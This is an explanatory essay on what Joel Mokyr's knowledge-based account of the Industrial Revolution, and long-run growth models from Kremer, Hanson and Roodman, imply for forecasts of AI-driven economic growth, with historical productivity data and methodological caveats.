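# What Knowledge-Driven Accounts of Industrialization Imply for AI and Economic Growth

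## The question and the concepts it needs

Industrialization is the shift from an economy of farms and workshops to one of machines and factories. It began in Britain in the second half of the eighteenth century, and economic historians still disagree about why. One influential account holds that the main cause was knowledge. In this account, Europeans became better at finding out how nature works, recording techniques, and passing this knowledge to people who could use it, so invention, which had come in isolated bursts, became continuous. The account's best-known advocate is Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern University and one of three winners of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics.

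Some people now argue from this history that because knowledge drove industrialization and artificial intelligence (AI) produces knowledge, AI will speed up growth as industrialization did. That conclusion could be false even if both premises are true, because what was scarce in 1750 may not be what is scarce now. It is also ambiguous, since "as industrialization did" could mean a modest rise in growth or an enormous one.

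### What changed around 1800

Between the early fourteenth century and the start of the eighteenth, income per person in Sweden and Britain rose and fell with almost no upward trend, even though the period brought the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. From the early nineteenth century, many industrial countries sustained growth of almost 2% a year, though the average for Britain and Sweden was nearer 1.5%. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a Nobel Prize background paper for general readers, is the source for both periods.

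"Stagnation" is a slight exaggeration. Mokyr (2008), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation*, rejects the idea that western Europeans lived no better in 1688 than in 1066. Growth was slow, uneven and sometimes reversible, but it compounded. Mokyr (2005), in *The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth*, illustrates the contrast with later growth using rates of 0.2% and 1.5% a year. Income multiplies by 3.3 in six centuries at the lower rate and in about eighty years at the higher one.

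### Useful knowledge and the cost of getting it

Useful knowledge is knowledge of nature and of techniques that people can apply to production. It has two parts. Propositional knowledge is knowledge of how the world is. It includes the laws of physics, but also tables of ocean currents and a farmer's observations about soil. Prescriptive knowledge is knowledge of how to do something, such as a recipe, a design or a set of instructions. Mokyr (1999), in *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, borrows a test from the philosopher Michael Polanyi: a proposition can be right or wrong, whereas an action can only succeed or fail. (In that early paper Mokyr keeps the phrase "useful knowledge" for the propositional kind; in later work it covers both.)

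People can use a technique with almost no idea why it works. Brewers made beer for centuries without knowing about yeast. Mokyr argues that techniques tend to be dead ends when all anyone knows is that they work. Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine of 1796 saved many lives, but no other vaccines followed until germ theory explained how infection worked. Without an explanation, inventors cannot tell which variations are worth trying, and improvements soon run out. Mokyr uses this to explain why industrialization continued after about 1820, which he considers a more important question than why it happened at all. An earlier cluster of great inventions in the fifteenth century, including movable type and cast iron, had petered out.

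A discovery that one person keeps secret does little for an economy, so access cost matters. This is what it takes for a person to find and understand knowledge that someone else already has. Mokyr splits it into four parts: learning that the knowledge exists, finding its cheapest source, acquiring it, and checking how far to trust it. Easy access can lead to better techniques, as it did in the Scottish iron industry. James Neilson learned of a French chemist's calculations of how gases expand with heat, ran his own experiments, and in 1828 introduced a hot-air blast for furnaces that saved a great deal of fuel.

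Tacit skill is skill that people learn by practice and cannot fully explain in writing. In eighteenth-century Europe it spread when craftsmen moved from town to town, and it could be lost when they died. Britain had unusually many mechanics, clockmakers and metalworkers who could read a drawing, allow for friction, and repeatedly build a device to specification. Mokyr calls this ability "competence", to distinguish it from the ability to invent.

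The Industrial Enlightenment is Mokyr's name for the eighteenth-century movement to gather, spread and apply useful knowledge. It rested on a belief that better knowledge could make production more efficient. Much of the work consisted of measuring and tabulating the properties of heat, iron and bricks, long before people understood them. Nuvolari (2026), in *Innovation as economic history*, treats the engineer John Smeaton as the movement's emblematic figure. Smeaton tested scale models of waterwheels to find which design performed best and was not much concerned with why. Mokyr accepts that most of the early inventions owed little to science directly, so it is a mistake to cite him for the claim that science caused the Industrial Revolution.

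### From air pressure to the diesel engine

Steam power is the standard illustration of how the two kinds of knowledge advance each other. *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition* (Cohen 2009) traces its start to the practical puzzle of why suction pumps would not lift water more than about ten metres. Galileo took an interest, and his followers repeated the effect with mercury. Evangelista Torricelli's work of 1643 established that the atmosphere has weight and that its pressure holds up the column of mercury. The space above the mercury was empty, which many philosophers had thought impossible. Otto von Guericke then built the first vacuum pump and publicly demonstrated the force of atmospheric pressure.

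Air that pushes that hard can do work. Christiaan Huygens sketched an engine that would use gunpowder to empty a cylinder of air. His assistant Denis Papin replaced the powder with water. The water would boil in the cylinder, and when the heat was removed, the steam would condense and leave a vacuum, so the atmosphere would push the piston in. Papin's proposal failed as a working machine. Thomas Newcomen, a craftsman, made the idea practical around 1710. He boiled the water in a separate vessel, sprayed cold water into the cylinder to condense the steam quickly, added a valve to let out stray air, and made the main valves open and close automatically. His engines pumped water from coal mines at up to fifteen strokes a minute.

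They wasted almost all of their fuel's energy. Smeaton raised the share that became useful work from about 0.5% to about 1% by changing one feature at a time. James Watt found the deeper fault, which was that each stroke threw away heat because the cylinder had to be hot to receive steam and cold to condense it. He kept the cylinder hot by letting the steam condense in a separate container.

After Watt, influence also ran the other way, from the machine to science. Engineers argued about whether high-pressure or low-pressure engines performed better, and in 1824 Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine against which to compare them all. James Joule and Rudolf Clausius helped turn such work into thermodynamics, the science of heat and work. In its modern form, Carnot's result sets a ceiling on efficiency:

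maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side),

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between boiling water (373 kelvin) and a warm room (300 kelvin) can never convert more than about 20% of its heat into work. The formula also tells an inventor where to look, since a hotter hot side raises the ceiling. Rudolf Diesel learned this theory from Carl von Linde in Munich and resolved to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rudolf Diesel*. He fell short of the ideal. His test engine of 1897 still reached 26.2%, when steam engines managed about 10%, by the figures in DieselNet's *Early History of the Diesel Engine*.

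In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) describes this back-and-forth as a positive feedback loop that "possibly diverges". The word "possibly" matters because a positive feedback loop can also die away. If each round of advances sets off another half as large, the total comes to twice the original advance. If each round is nine-tenths the size of the last, the total is ten times the original. The total grows without limit only if each round is at least as large as the one before.

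The time each round takes also matters. Roughly seventy years passed between Torricelli and Newcomen, about 110 between Newcomen and Carnot, and about seventy between Carnot and Diesel's engine. AI could make each round larger, or it could only make the rounds come faster. If it only made them faster, and each round was still smaller than the last, progress would speed up briefly and then level off.

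Steam is also the example that best supports the knowledge account. By contrast, Nuvolari quotes the historian Donald Cardwell's judgment that the textile machines of the same period used nothing that "would have puzzled Archimedes".

### Measuring a speed-up

Economists usually track technical progress through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour, capital and land. To estimate its growth, they subtract the growth of each input, weighted by its share of income, from the growth of output, and treat the remainder as progress. Leaving land aside, if output and capital both grow by 3% and labour by 1%, and capital earns a third of income and labour the rest, TFP growth is 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. The remainder also includes the effects of better organisation and measurement error.

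In Aventine's 2025 interview *What History Tells Us About the Promise of AI*, Mokyr argues that national accounts miss much of the benefit of things like GPS and WhatsApp, a view he admits is controversial. If he is right, a surge of AI-made knowledge could improve lives by more than growth statistics show.

Two further terms come from the debate about AI. AI takeoff is the period in which AI's effects grow from modest to very large, and takeoff speed is how long that takes. Takeoff speed is separate from the economy's growth rate. A takeoff could last three years and end in 5% growth, or last forty years and end in 30% growth. Explosive growth has two meanings that writers often mix. In formal models, it is growth whose rate keeps rising. In forecasts, it is usually growth above a threshold, either about ten times today's rate or 30% a year. An economy growing at a constant rate above 30%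 a year would meet only the forecasting definition, while one whose growth rate rose from 0.1% to 0.2% to 0.4% over centuries would meet only the formal one, for as long as that pattern lasted.

Doubling times show the differences between these futures more clearly than percentages do. At a steady annual growth rate g, doubling takes ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, or about 70 divided by the percentage rate when growth is slow.

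| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 347 years | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 times | 4.3 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times | 2,620 times |

Income doubles in about 35 years at 2% annual growth and in about 14 years at 5%. At 30%, an economy grows more in a decade than it would in a century at 2%.

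The historical analogy can be applied to AI in two ways that give very different growth rates. On Mokyr's illustrative rates, industrialization raised growth from 0.2% to 1.5%, which is both a gain of 1.3 percentage points and a 7.5-fold increase. If AI adds 1.3 points to today's 2%, growth becomes 3.3%, with a doubling time of 21 years. If it multiplies 2% by 7.5, growth becomes 15%, with a doubling time of five years. The analogy alone gives no reason to favour either. These historical figures are for output per person, so a forecast of total output must also include population growth.

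### Two readings of the history

On one reading, the limit before industrialization was the rate at which people produced and spread knowledge. Mokyr gives the main argument for this. Skilled artisans had worked for centuries in southern and eastern Asia as well as Europe, making small improvements that eventually ran out. The new element in eighteenth-century Europe was a steady supply of systematic knowledge from outside the workshop. If knowledge was the limit, AI bears on it directly, because a system that can search and explain a literature makes knowledge easier to find and acquire, though the work of checking it may shrink less. The Nobel Prize background paper suggests that AI could strengthen the feedback between the two kinds of knowledge, and Mokyr calls AI "a fabulous RA" (research assistant).

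The other reading holds that ideas were already plentiful and that skill, culture or adoption held growth back. Cohen surveyed a dozen or so crafts to which seventeenth-century scholars tried to apply mathematics, among them gunnery, drainage and navigation. By 1700 hardly any craftsman had changed how he worked, and the urgency of the problem made no difference. This was because real conditions were messier than the models, craftsmen could not follow the mathematics, and many scholars thought it beneath them to deal with craftsmen as equals. Papin's engine likewise had little practical effect until Newcomen took it up. Adoption was a separate obstacle. The weavers of Lyon fought the Jacquard loom so hard that its promoters needed military protection. Nuvolari observes that Mokyr's own recent work gives mechanical skill more and more weight.

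If the second reading is right, most of a large supply of new ideas will go unused until people can build them and firms and governments are willing to change. How long that takes depends partly on whether AI can also supply the missing skill, for instance by guiding a technician through an unfamiliar repair or by controlling a robot. Both readings can also be true, but at different times. Knowledge may have been the main limit in 1750, and if it becomes abundant now, skill or adoption may be the next one.

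Mokyr does not draw the strong conclusion himself, so anyone who cites him in support of 30% growth is going beyond what he has argued. He told Aventine that it would be "rash and irresponsible" to say how AI will change things. He does not expect abundance, and would be content if AI kept climate change, public debt and ageing from making societies worse off. In the Nobel lecture he worries that institutions, which in the past usually adapted to new technology, though slowly, may not keep up this time.

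Testing the inference requires dating the acceleration and examining forecasts that extend the long-run growth record. It also requires determining whether ideas, access or skill was scarce, and whether coal, wages or land explain more. The next steps are to estimate the returns to research, add automated researchers, and allow for bottlenecks, slow adoption and secrecy. The final steps are to consider the chance of a stall, review the prize-winning theories, and judge what the industrial record supports.

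## Dating the acceleration and the long lag before it

Estimating a takeoff speed from the Industrial Revolution requires a start date, an end date and a single measure of growth. Historians offer several of each. Depending on which are used, the takeoff in British growth lasted about four hundred years or fewer than thirty.

### The order of events

Movable-type printing spread across Europe after 1450. Over the next two centuries, literacy in England rose and books became far cheaper. Merchants in western Europe gained commercial courts, marine insurance, bills of exchange and double-entry bookkeeping. The Scientific Revolution of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries brought precise measurement and repeatable experiments. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the English Crown shared power with Parliament.

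The famous machines came later, in 1769, when Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, a machine for spinning cotton, and Watt patented his improved steam engine. Even then, income rose slowly. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) puts growth in British output per worker at 0.43% a year from 1770 to 1800, 0.31% from 1800 to 1830 and 0.92% from 1830 to 1860.

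Roughly three centuries passed between the first printed books and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, and another sixty years passed between those machines and fast growth. An explanation that fits one lag may not fit the other.

### Productivity growth from 1250 to 1870

Before 1800, income per person is a poor guide to technical progress because plague affected it so strongly. The Black Death of 1348 cut England's population by about a third. The survivors had more land each, so their labour was worth more. Real wages rose by 161% between 1270 and 1440, with almost no improvement in technique. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity in a way that removes this effect.

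Their simplest model has two inputs, labour and a fixed amount of land. Employers hire until the wage equals what the last worker adds to output, which gives

W = (1 − α) × A × (Z ÷ L)^α,

where W is the real wage, A is total factor productivity, Z is land and L is labour. The exponent α measures how far wages fall as more people crowd onto the same land. In logarithms the equation becomes

log A = log W + α log L + a constant,

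so anyone who knows wages, population and α can work out how productivity changed.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate α from the Black Death by comparing the rise in wages between the 1340s and the 1360s with the fall in population, and get 0.70. (They skip the 1350s because a law of 1351 capped wages.) With that value, if population doubles and wages stay the same, productivity must have risen by 62% (a factor of 2^0.7). If wages instead fall by 38%, productivity has not changed. England's productivity barely changed between 1300 and 1630. Its population halved and then recovered, and by 1630 both wages and population were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. After that, the two began to rise together.

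The wage series covers unskilled building workers, whom employers hired more freely than they did serfs. The population figures before 1540 come from manorial records and tithing payments and are less reliable than the later ones. The fuller model adds capital and lets population respond to income and plague. Before 1760, its capital estimates come from interest rates. From 1760, it uses data on land rents and the capital stock to let the importance of land change.

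| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade before 1600 | From 1600 to about 1810 | After about 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| With capital and population response | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With land's importance also changing | 0% | 2% | 5% |

All three versions favour a start around 1600, but the date is uncertain. The simplest version gives a 59% chance that growth began before 1640 and a 73% chance that it began before 1680. The team fixed the second date, 1810, in advance to represent the Industrial Revolution, so the model estimates the size of that acceleration but not its timing.

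A start around 1600 does not fit some theories well. It comes before the Glorious Revolution, and the simplest version shows no jump afterwards, with growth of 4.2% per decade from 1640 to 1680 and 4.5% from 1680 to 1810. It is also too early for the Industrial Enlightenment or steam power to have started the growth, though either could have sustained it. Printing, literacy, the Reformation and overseas trade fit the date better. Someone who holds that knowledge drove growth can cite printing, but the date alone does not favour printing over trade.

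The last row of the table depends on how much production relied on land. After 1760 labour and capital grew very fast, while land rents rose only modestly. If production had needed land as much as before, rents would have soared. Bouscasse and colleagues infer that a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before industrialization but by only 0.29% in 1860, a fall they link to coal-fired steam power. Once the model allows for this fall, much less productivity growth is needed to explain why wages rose while population surged.

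They add that economists can call this change productivity growth or structural change, depending on how detailed a model they use. But forecasters have to choose one of the two. Productivity growth rises about fivefold after 1810 in the first two versions, and two and a half times in the third. A forecast that applies the fivefold rise to AI and then adds a boost because AI removes the need for scarce labour would count the same effect twice.

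Each invention also raises wages more when land constrains production less. In a version of the model that allows for changes in days worked, productivity growth of 6% per decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land mattered as much as it did before industrialization, and eighteenfold if it mattered only as much as it did in 1860.

The method counts anything that raises wages at a given population as productivity growth, including better institutions, foreign trade and colonial exploitation. It also assumes that wages reflected what workers produced, though a slow weakening of employers' power over workers would bias the result only a little. The dating holds up well when Bouscasse and colleagues substitute other wage and population series. They estimate that productivity nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850, whereas an earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark shows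 England no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues trace part of the gap to an error in the best-known version of Clark's series.

### Slow growth during the Industrial Revolution

The standard figures around 1980 showed a sudden take-off, with productivity growing by 1.3% a year between 1801 and 1830. Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, built new indices of industrial production and found that industry had grown about a third more slowly than those figures implied. Because output at the end of the period was known, slower growth meant that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century was nearly twice what historians had assumed. Nicholas Crafts reached a similar conclusion for the whole economy, and the result became known as the Crafts–Harley view.

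Better data have since confirmed the outline. These are the estimates in Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*:

| Period | Growth in output per hour worked (% a year) | TFP growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1760–1780 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1780–1800 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 1830–1856 | 1.11 | 0.46 |
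| 1856–1873 | 2.06 | 1.34 |
| 1873–1913 | 1.06 | 0.68 |

Bouscasse and colleagues' preferred rates of 2% and 5% per decade come to about 0.2% and 0.5% a year, close to Crafts's figures up to 1856. They worked mainly from wages and population, whereas Crafts worked from output, capital and hours, so the agreement is good evidence that growth before 1830 was slow. Estimates of working hours are the weakest part of Crafts's table, and one alternative series would make output per hour fall between 1760 and 1800. Later work also found that Britain was more industrialized by 1750 than previously thought, so industrial workers' productivity rose somewhat faster than the revised estimates of the 1980s implied. Crafts still considers the overall view basically intact.

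The table shows no obvious end date for the acceleration either. Productivity growth peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, fell back, and reached a higher peak of 2.44% a year between 1950 and 1973. Britain therefore offers no precedent for a forecast that AI will lift growth to a new and permanent level.

### Why a fast sector barely moves the total

An economy's growth rate is the average of its sectors' growth rates, weighted by their shares of output. Suppose one sector makes up 5% of output and grows at 8% a year, while everything else grows at 1%. Total growth is then 0.05 × 8 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.35%, only about a third of a percentage point more than if every sector grew at 1%.

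If relative prices stay the same, its share increases every year:

| Years elapsed | Fast sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 9% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 17% | 2.2% |
| 30 | 28% | 3.0% |
| 40 | 43% | 4.0% |
| 50 | 60% | 5.2% |

Growth accelerates over these fifty years only because the fast sector becomes a larger part of the economy; nothing about the technology changes. An observer in the first decade could easily conclude that the technology was a disappointment.

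Constant prices are a generous assumption, because rapid progress usually makes a product cheaper. If the price falls as fast as the sector's relative output rises, the sector's share of spending stays at 5% and total growth stays at 1.35% indefinitely. For that share to rise, people must buy enough extra to more than offset the lower price. British cotton makers found many buyers abroad, but had to keep lowering their prices. The price of Britain's exports relative to its imports fell by about 44% between 1801 and 1840.

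Steam power improved quickly in the late eighteenth century, but the sector was too small to add much to overall growth. Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, estimates that productivity in supplying steam power rose by 6.7% a year between 1760 and 1800. Because steam's share of output was about 0.04%, this added only roughly 0.003 percentage points to annual growth. By contrast, cotton, wool, iron, canals, shipping and railways together accounted for 0.34 of the 0.56 percentage points of annual growth in total factor productivity between 1780 and 1860.

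### Explanations of the lag

One explanation is that there was too little science to apply. The Nobel Prize background paper describes natural philosophy and practical technique as developing largely apart before the Industrial Revolution. That could help explain why the discoveries of the seventeenth century did not immediately produce fast growth. It cannot explain why productivity started to rise around 1600, decades before the experiments on air pressure. After 1769, weak science probably slowed improvement more than it prevented invention. Engineers did not understand the steam engine well when they were trying to improve it, and its fuel costs stayed high for decades.

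AI starts from a much better position because it can draw on centuries of written science, much of it in digital form. A forecaster who applies the whole lag from 1450 to AI assumes that society must build this body of knowledge again. That work remains only in fields where the underlying science is missing or nobody has written down what practitioners know.

Missing skills fit the second lag better. Half of the most important patents granted between 1702 and 1841 had appeared by 1794, but half of all patents in that period came after 1823. The breakthroughs came first, and the many small improvements that made them profitable came a generation later. Formal education did not help at first, since the quality of British labour, measured by years of schooling, hardly changed between 1700 and 1830. It then improved by 0.13% a year until 1856. Years of schooling exclude what apprentices learned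 in workshops, however, so these figures cannot show that practical skill stood still. Industrial economies now have the engineers, technicians and supply chains that Britain lacked in 1769, but they still need people who can redesign work around AI.

Growth was slow between 1769 and 1830 in large part because the fast-growing sectors were a small share of the economy. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers. Their small share cannot explain the earlier lag, because hardly any sector was growing fast before the 1760s. For AI, the useful figures are the share of spending that goes to AI services and the share of other sectors' work that AI makes cheaper. Both can start higher than they did for steam. By Crafts's estimates, American producers of computers, software and communications equipment already accounted for 1.4% of nonfarm business output in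 1974–1990, about 35 times steam's share before 1800.

Population growth explains a lag in living standards more than a lag in productivity. Population grew 0.36% a year between 1700 and 1770 and 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. The older economy could have absorbed annual growth of a little under 0.5% without wages falling. Crafts calculates that the additional people would once have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, workers' real earnings rose by 11.6% between 1770 and 1820. On this view, the economy's productive capacity improved more than the slow wage growth suggests, and Bouscasse and colleagues reach the same conclusion using a different method. Rich countries today have slow-growing populations and depend much less on land, so population growth should be only a small drag on living standards. The closest modern equivalent would be the number of AI systems growing faster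 than the supply of electricity and equipment they need. Total output could then rise quickly while output per system fell.

The effect of war is harder to test. Britain fought France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815 and borrowed heavily to do so, which may have diverted savings from private investment. The timing gives this some support. Output per worker fell slightly between 1810 and 1820, then grew by about 0.7% a year in the 1820s and 1.4% in the 1830s. The capital stock grew by 1.6% a year from 1800 to 1830 and by 3% from 1830 to 1856. In Crafts's accounts, extra capital per hour worked supplied about two-thirds of the increase in labour productivity growth between those two periods. But railway building could have produced much of the same pattern, and productivity growth was already slow before 1780. The lesson for AI is only that a war or debt crisis could delay growth by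 making capital scarce, even while the technology kept improving.

Britain began the sixty years after 1769 with very small modern industries, and during that time it doubled its population and fought France. All three could slow economic growth without any shortage of ideas, so those sixty years are not a general measure of how long useful knowledge takes to affect an economy.

### Choosing dates before calculating a speed

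The most common mistake in using this history is to pick the start date that gives the takeoff speed one already expects. The table shows how much the speed can vary with the start date. It uses two possible end dates: 1830, when growth in output per hour first rose above 1% a year, and 1856, when it reached about 2%.

| Start date | Reason for choosing it | Years to 1830 | Years to 1856 |
|---|---|---|---|
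| 1450 | Printing begins to spread | 380 | 406 |
| 1600 | Productivity growth begins | 230 | 256 |
| 1769 | Arkwright's and Watt's patents | 61 | 87 |
| 1830 | Output per hour speeds up | – | 26 |

Someone who expects AI to transform the economy slowly can measure the historical lag from printing, while someone who expects a fast takeoff can start in 1830. The starting date for AI is also open to choice. A 61-year lag gives 2017 if it starts in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name, and 2083 if it starts in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The first forecast has already failed, and the second would suit a sceptic.

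A fair comparison defines each milestone by what happened and uses the same definitions for both cases. The start might be the first commercial use of the central technology, and the end might be the first decade in which economy-wide output per hour grows at twice its earlier rate. The forecaster should choose these definitions before calculating anything, then report how the answer changes under other reasonable ones. If the answer ranges from thirty years to three hundred, the history has not determined a takeoff speed, and the forecast depends on the forecaster's reason for preferring one date.

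## Judging forecasts that extend the long-run growth record

The simplest argument from economic history in forecasts about AI is that growth has sped up before and so can speed up again. Most people who argue this way look beyond Britain and use estimates, spanning thousands of years, of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives typical figures. Growth in world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took about 6,400 years and the next about 500. Continuing the pattern implies growth of 30% a year within a few decades.

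Whether to continue it depends on what caused it, and on whether the early figures are any good.

### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) gives the best-known explanation. More people produce more ideas, because each person has some chance of inventing something and the cost of an invention doesn't depend on how many people use it. Ideas raise output, which supports more people. Kremer assumes that for most of history, whenever income rose above a certain level, population grew until crowding on the land pushed income back down. The larger population then produced ideas even faster.

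Let P be population and A the level of technology, with α measuring the effect of crowding on the land, as in Bouscasse and colleagues' wage equation. Income per person is then A ÷ P^α. For income to stay constant, population must grow 1/α times as fast as technology. Technology grows in proportion to the number of possible inventors, at a rate of g × P, where g is each person's research productivity. Together these give

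growth rate of population = (g ÷ α) × P.

In Kremer's model, the growth rate doubles whenever population doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If one takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250, and infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years. This is called hyperbolic growth, whereas exponential growth has a fixed rate. Kremer also considers a version where each invention adds only a fixed amount to technology. The growth rate still rises with population, though less than proportionally, so hyperbolic growth does not require ideas to stay equally easy to find.

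Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. In the best-fitting line, annual population growth rises by 0.524 percentage points for every additional billion people, and the line passes almost exactly through the origin.

| Year | World population (billions) | Annual growth on Kremer's line | Annual growth to the next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
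| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3.02 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4.45 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

Rising seas provided another test around 10,000 BC, when they cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If Kremer is right, the larger regions, which began with more people, should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and 4.9 people per square kilometre, against 0.36 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. Tasmanians lacked polished stone tools and had forgotten how to make bone ones. The last people on Flinders Island had died out thousands of years before. If size made no difference, the chance of the four regions still inhabited ranking in order of size would be 1 in 24. Five regions are a small sample, though, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may have started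 with better plants and animals to domesticate.

Falling birth rates broke the feedback loop between population and technology. In Kremer's fuller model, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, so incomes rise, and above a certain income people have fewer children. Extra output then raises incomes instead of population, so the number of inventors no longer grows with output. Davidson dates the change to about 1880 in developed countries. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended the population curve and announced, apparently as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Kremer's line, continued from the 1990 population, reaches infinity in about the same year. The curve had fitted for millennia but failed once extra output stopped increasing the population, a change nobody could have predicted from the curve alone.

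Kremer's and Mokyr's accounts are both about ideas, but they do not support the same forecast. Kremer counts potential inventors and treats their individual productivity, g, as roughly steady over the long run. Mokyr's Industrial Enlightenment would be a rise in g, since the same number of people could find and use more knowledge. Kremer accepts that g may have risen around 1800, but such a rise would depart from the long-run trend, so a forecaster cannot cite Mokyr as a reason to extend that trend.

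### Hanson's growth modes and Roodman's random trend

Kremer saw one accelerating curve in the growth record, but the economist Robin Hanson divided it into separate eras, or "modes". *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) used 54 estimates of world product over two million years, most of them from the economist Brad De Long, who had derived the early ones from population. In Hanson's preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years once industry has fully taken over. Output grew more than a hundred times faster in each era than in the one before. Another jump of that size, which would probably come within a century, would reduce the doubling time to about two weeks. Hanson called this fantastic, but added that forecasts of the earlier jumps would have sounded just as fantastic.

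The number depends heavily on how one fits the curve. A simpler model in the same paper gives doubling times between about eighteen days and four years. In a June 1998 message, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson had put the range at one month to four years and the date within about fifty years. The abstract of a later version of the paper says only that the record "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days.

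None of these deadlines has passed, but the preferred model also implied that world output would double in about 13 years in the early twenty-first century. The doubling took about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson checked the model by refitting it to data up to 1900 only. The refitted model gave 22-fold growth for the twentieth century, when actual growth was 37-fold, and it put industry's takeover in 2060 instead of 2020. The estimated growth rate of the industrial mode hardly changed, so Hanson concluded that the method was worse at dates than at growth rates.

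Hanson also looked for something that was already growing at the industrial rate before industry dominated. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Hanson took this as weak evidence that the new growth mode depended on specialists exchanging knowledge, which is close to Mokyr's view. The evidence is weak because many small things grow fast in any period, and a matching rate does not show that one of them caused the wider growth.

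In 2020 David Roodman, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to a single accelerating trend but added random shocks. The data run from 10,000 BCE, when Roodman estimates that world product was $400 for each of four million people, to 2019. In the model, growth tends to rise with the size of the economy, but shocks can raise or lower output, and later growth starts from the new level. A plague can therefore delay takeoff by centuries, and an early invention can bring it forward. Roodman simulated 10,000 such histories. In the runs starting from 10,000 BCE, the median year in which output became infinite was 1527. In those starting from 2019, it was 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

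The simulations fit most of the record well, with two exceptions. When Roodman fitted the model only to earlier data, actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of its predictions each time, so nineteenth-century growth was faster than the earlier trend implied. The four most recent figures, all since 1990, were low relative to its predictions, which means recent growth has been slower than the trend implied. Roodman did not expect infinite output and took the model's projection of it as a sign that the world economy is unstable. In a version that let growth use up natural resources, the boom ended in collapse.

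### How much the premodern data can support

Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all relied on early population estimates, the weakest part of the argument. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also compared several other datasets, including archaeological ones, and found almost no evidence that the modern speed-up continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the data at least as well.

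A modest error in one population estimate would remove the ancient acceleration. Kremer's data have 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth averages 0.037% a year before the year 1 and 0.061% after it. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the averages become 0.042% and 0.034%, and growth slowed. Kremer argues that random errors should hide a link between population and growth, not create one. That is true of random errors, but the argument does not apply if historians filled gaps in the data by assumption.

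A commenter on Garfinkel's post accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argues that dropping them removes only one piece of evidence for a continuous trend. Dropping them also removes a piece of evidence against the trend, since growth in those centuries was slower than the trend predicts. The better data, from 1500 on, show growth rising over several centuries, which a model of three constant growth rates fits badly. Davidson answers that one slow transition could produce the same rise. Bouscasse and colleagues find that English productivity stayed flat from 1300 to about 1600, which also fits a late transition better than a trend ten thousand years old, though England is only one country.

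If Garfinkel is right, little evidence supports dates such as 2047, because one past transition, or two if farming counts, cannot show when the next will happen. It also does not rule out another. Davidson argues that anyone who wants to rule one out has to explain why growth jumped in the past but cannot do so again.

### AI workers in place of a growing population

Davidson's main argument does not need the trend at all. It asks what would happen if AI repaired the link that broke when birth rates fell. Output cannot buy more people, but it could buy more AI systems, and if these can do the work of people, including research, the loop closes again:

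more ideas → more output → more AI systems → more ideas.

Roodman gives a simple example of why this makes growth accelerate. Suppose output equals technology multiplied by all other inputs, and both start at 1. Investment over one generation raises both to 2, so output rises to 2 × 2, or 4. With four times as much to invest, the next generation adds 4 to each instead of 1. Both reach 6 and output reaches 36, a ninefold rise after the previous fourfold one. If labour could not grow with investment, the second rise would be much smaller.

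Kremer's history now serves as evidence that such a loop once worked, but the forecast depends on what AI can do. Davidson thinks growth above 30% a year would require AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, in ordinary production as well as research.

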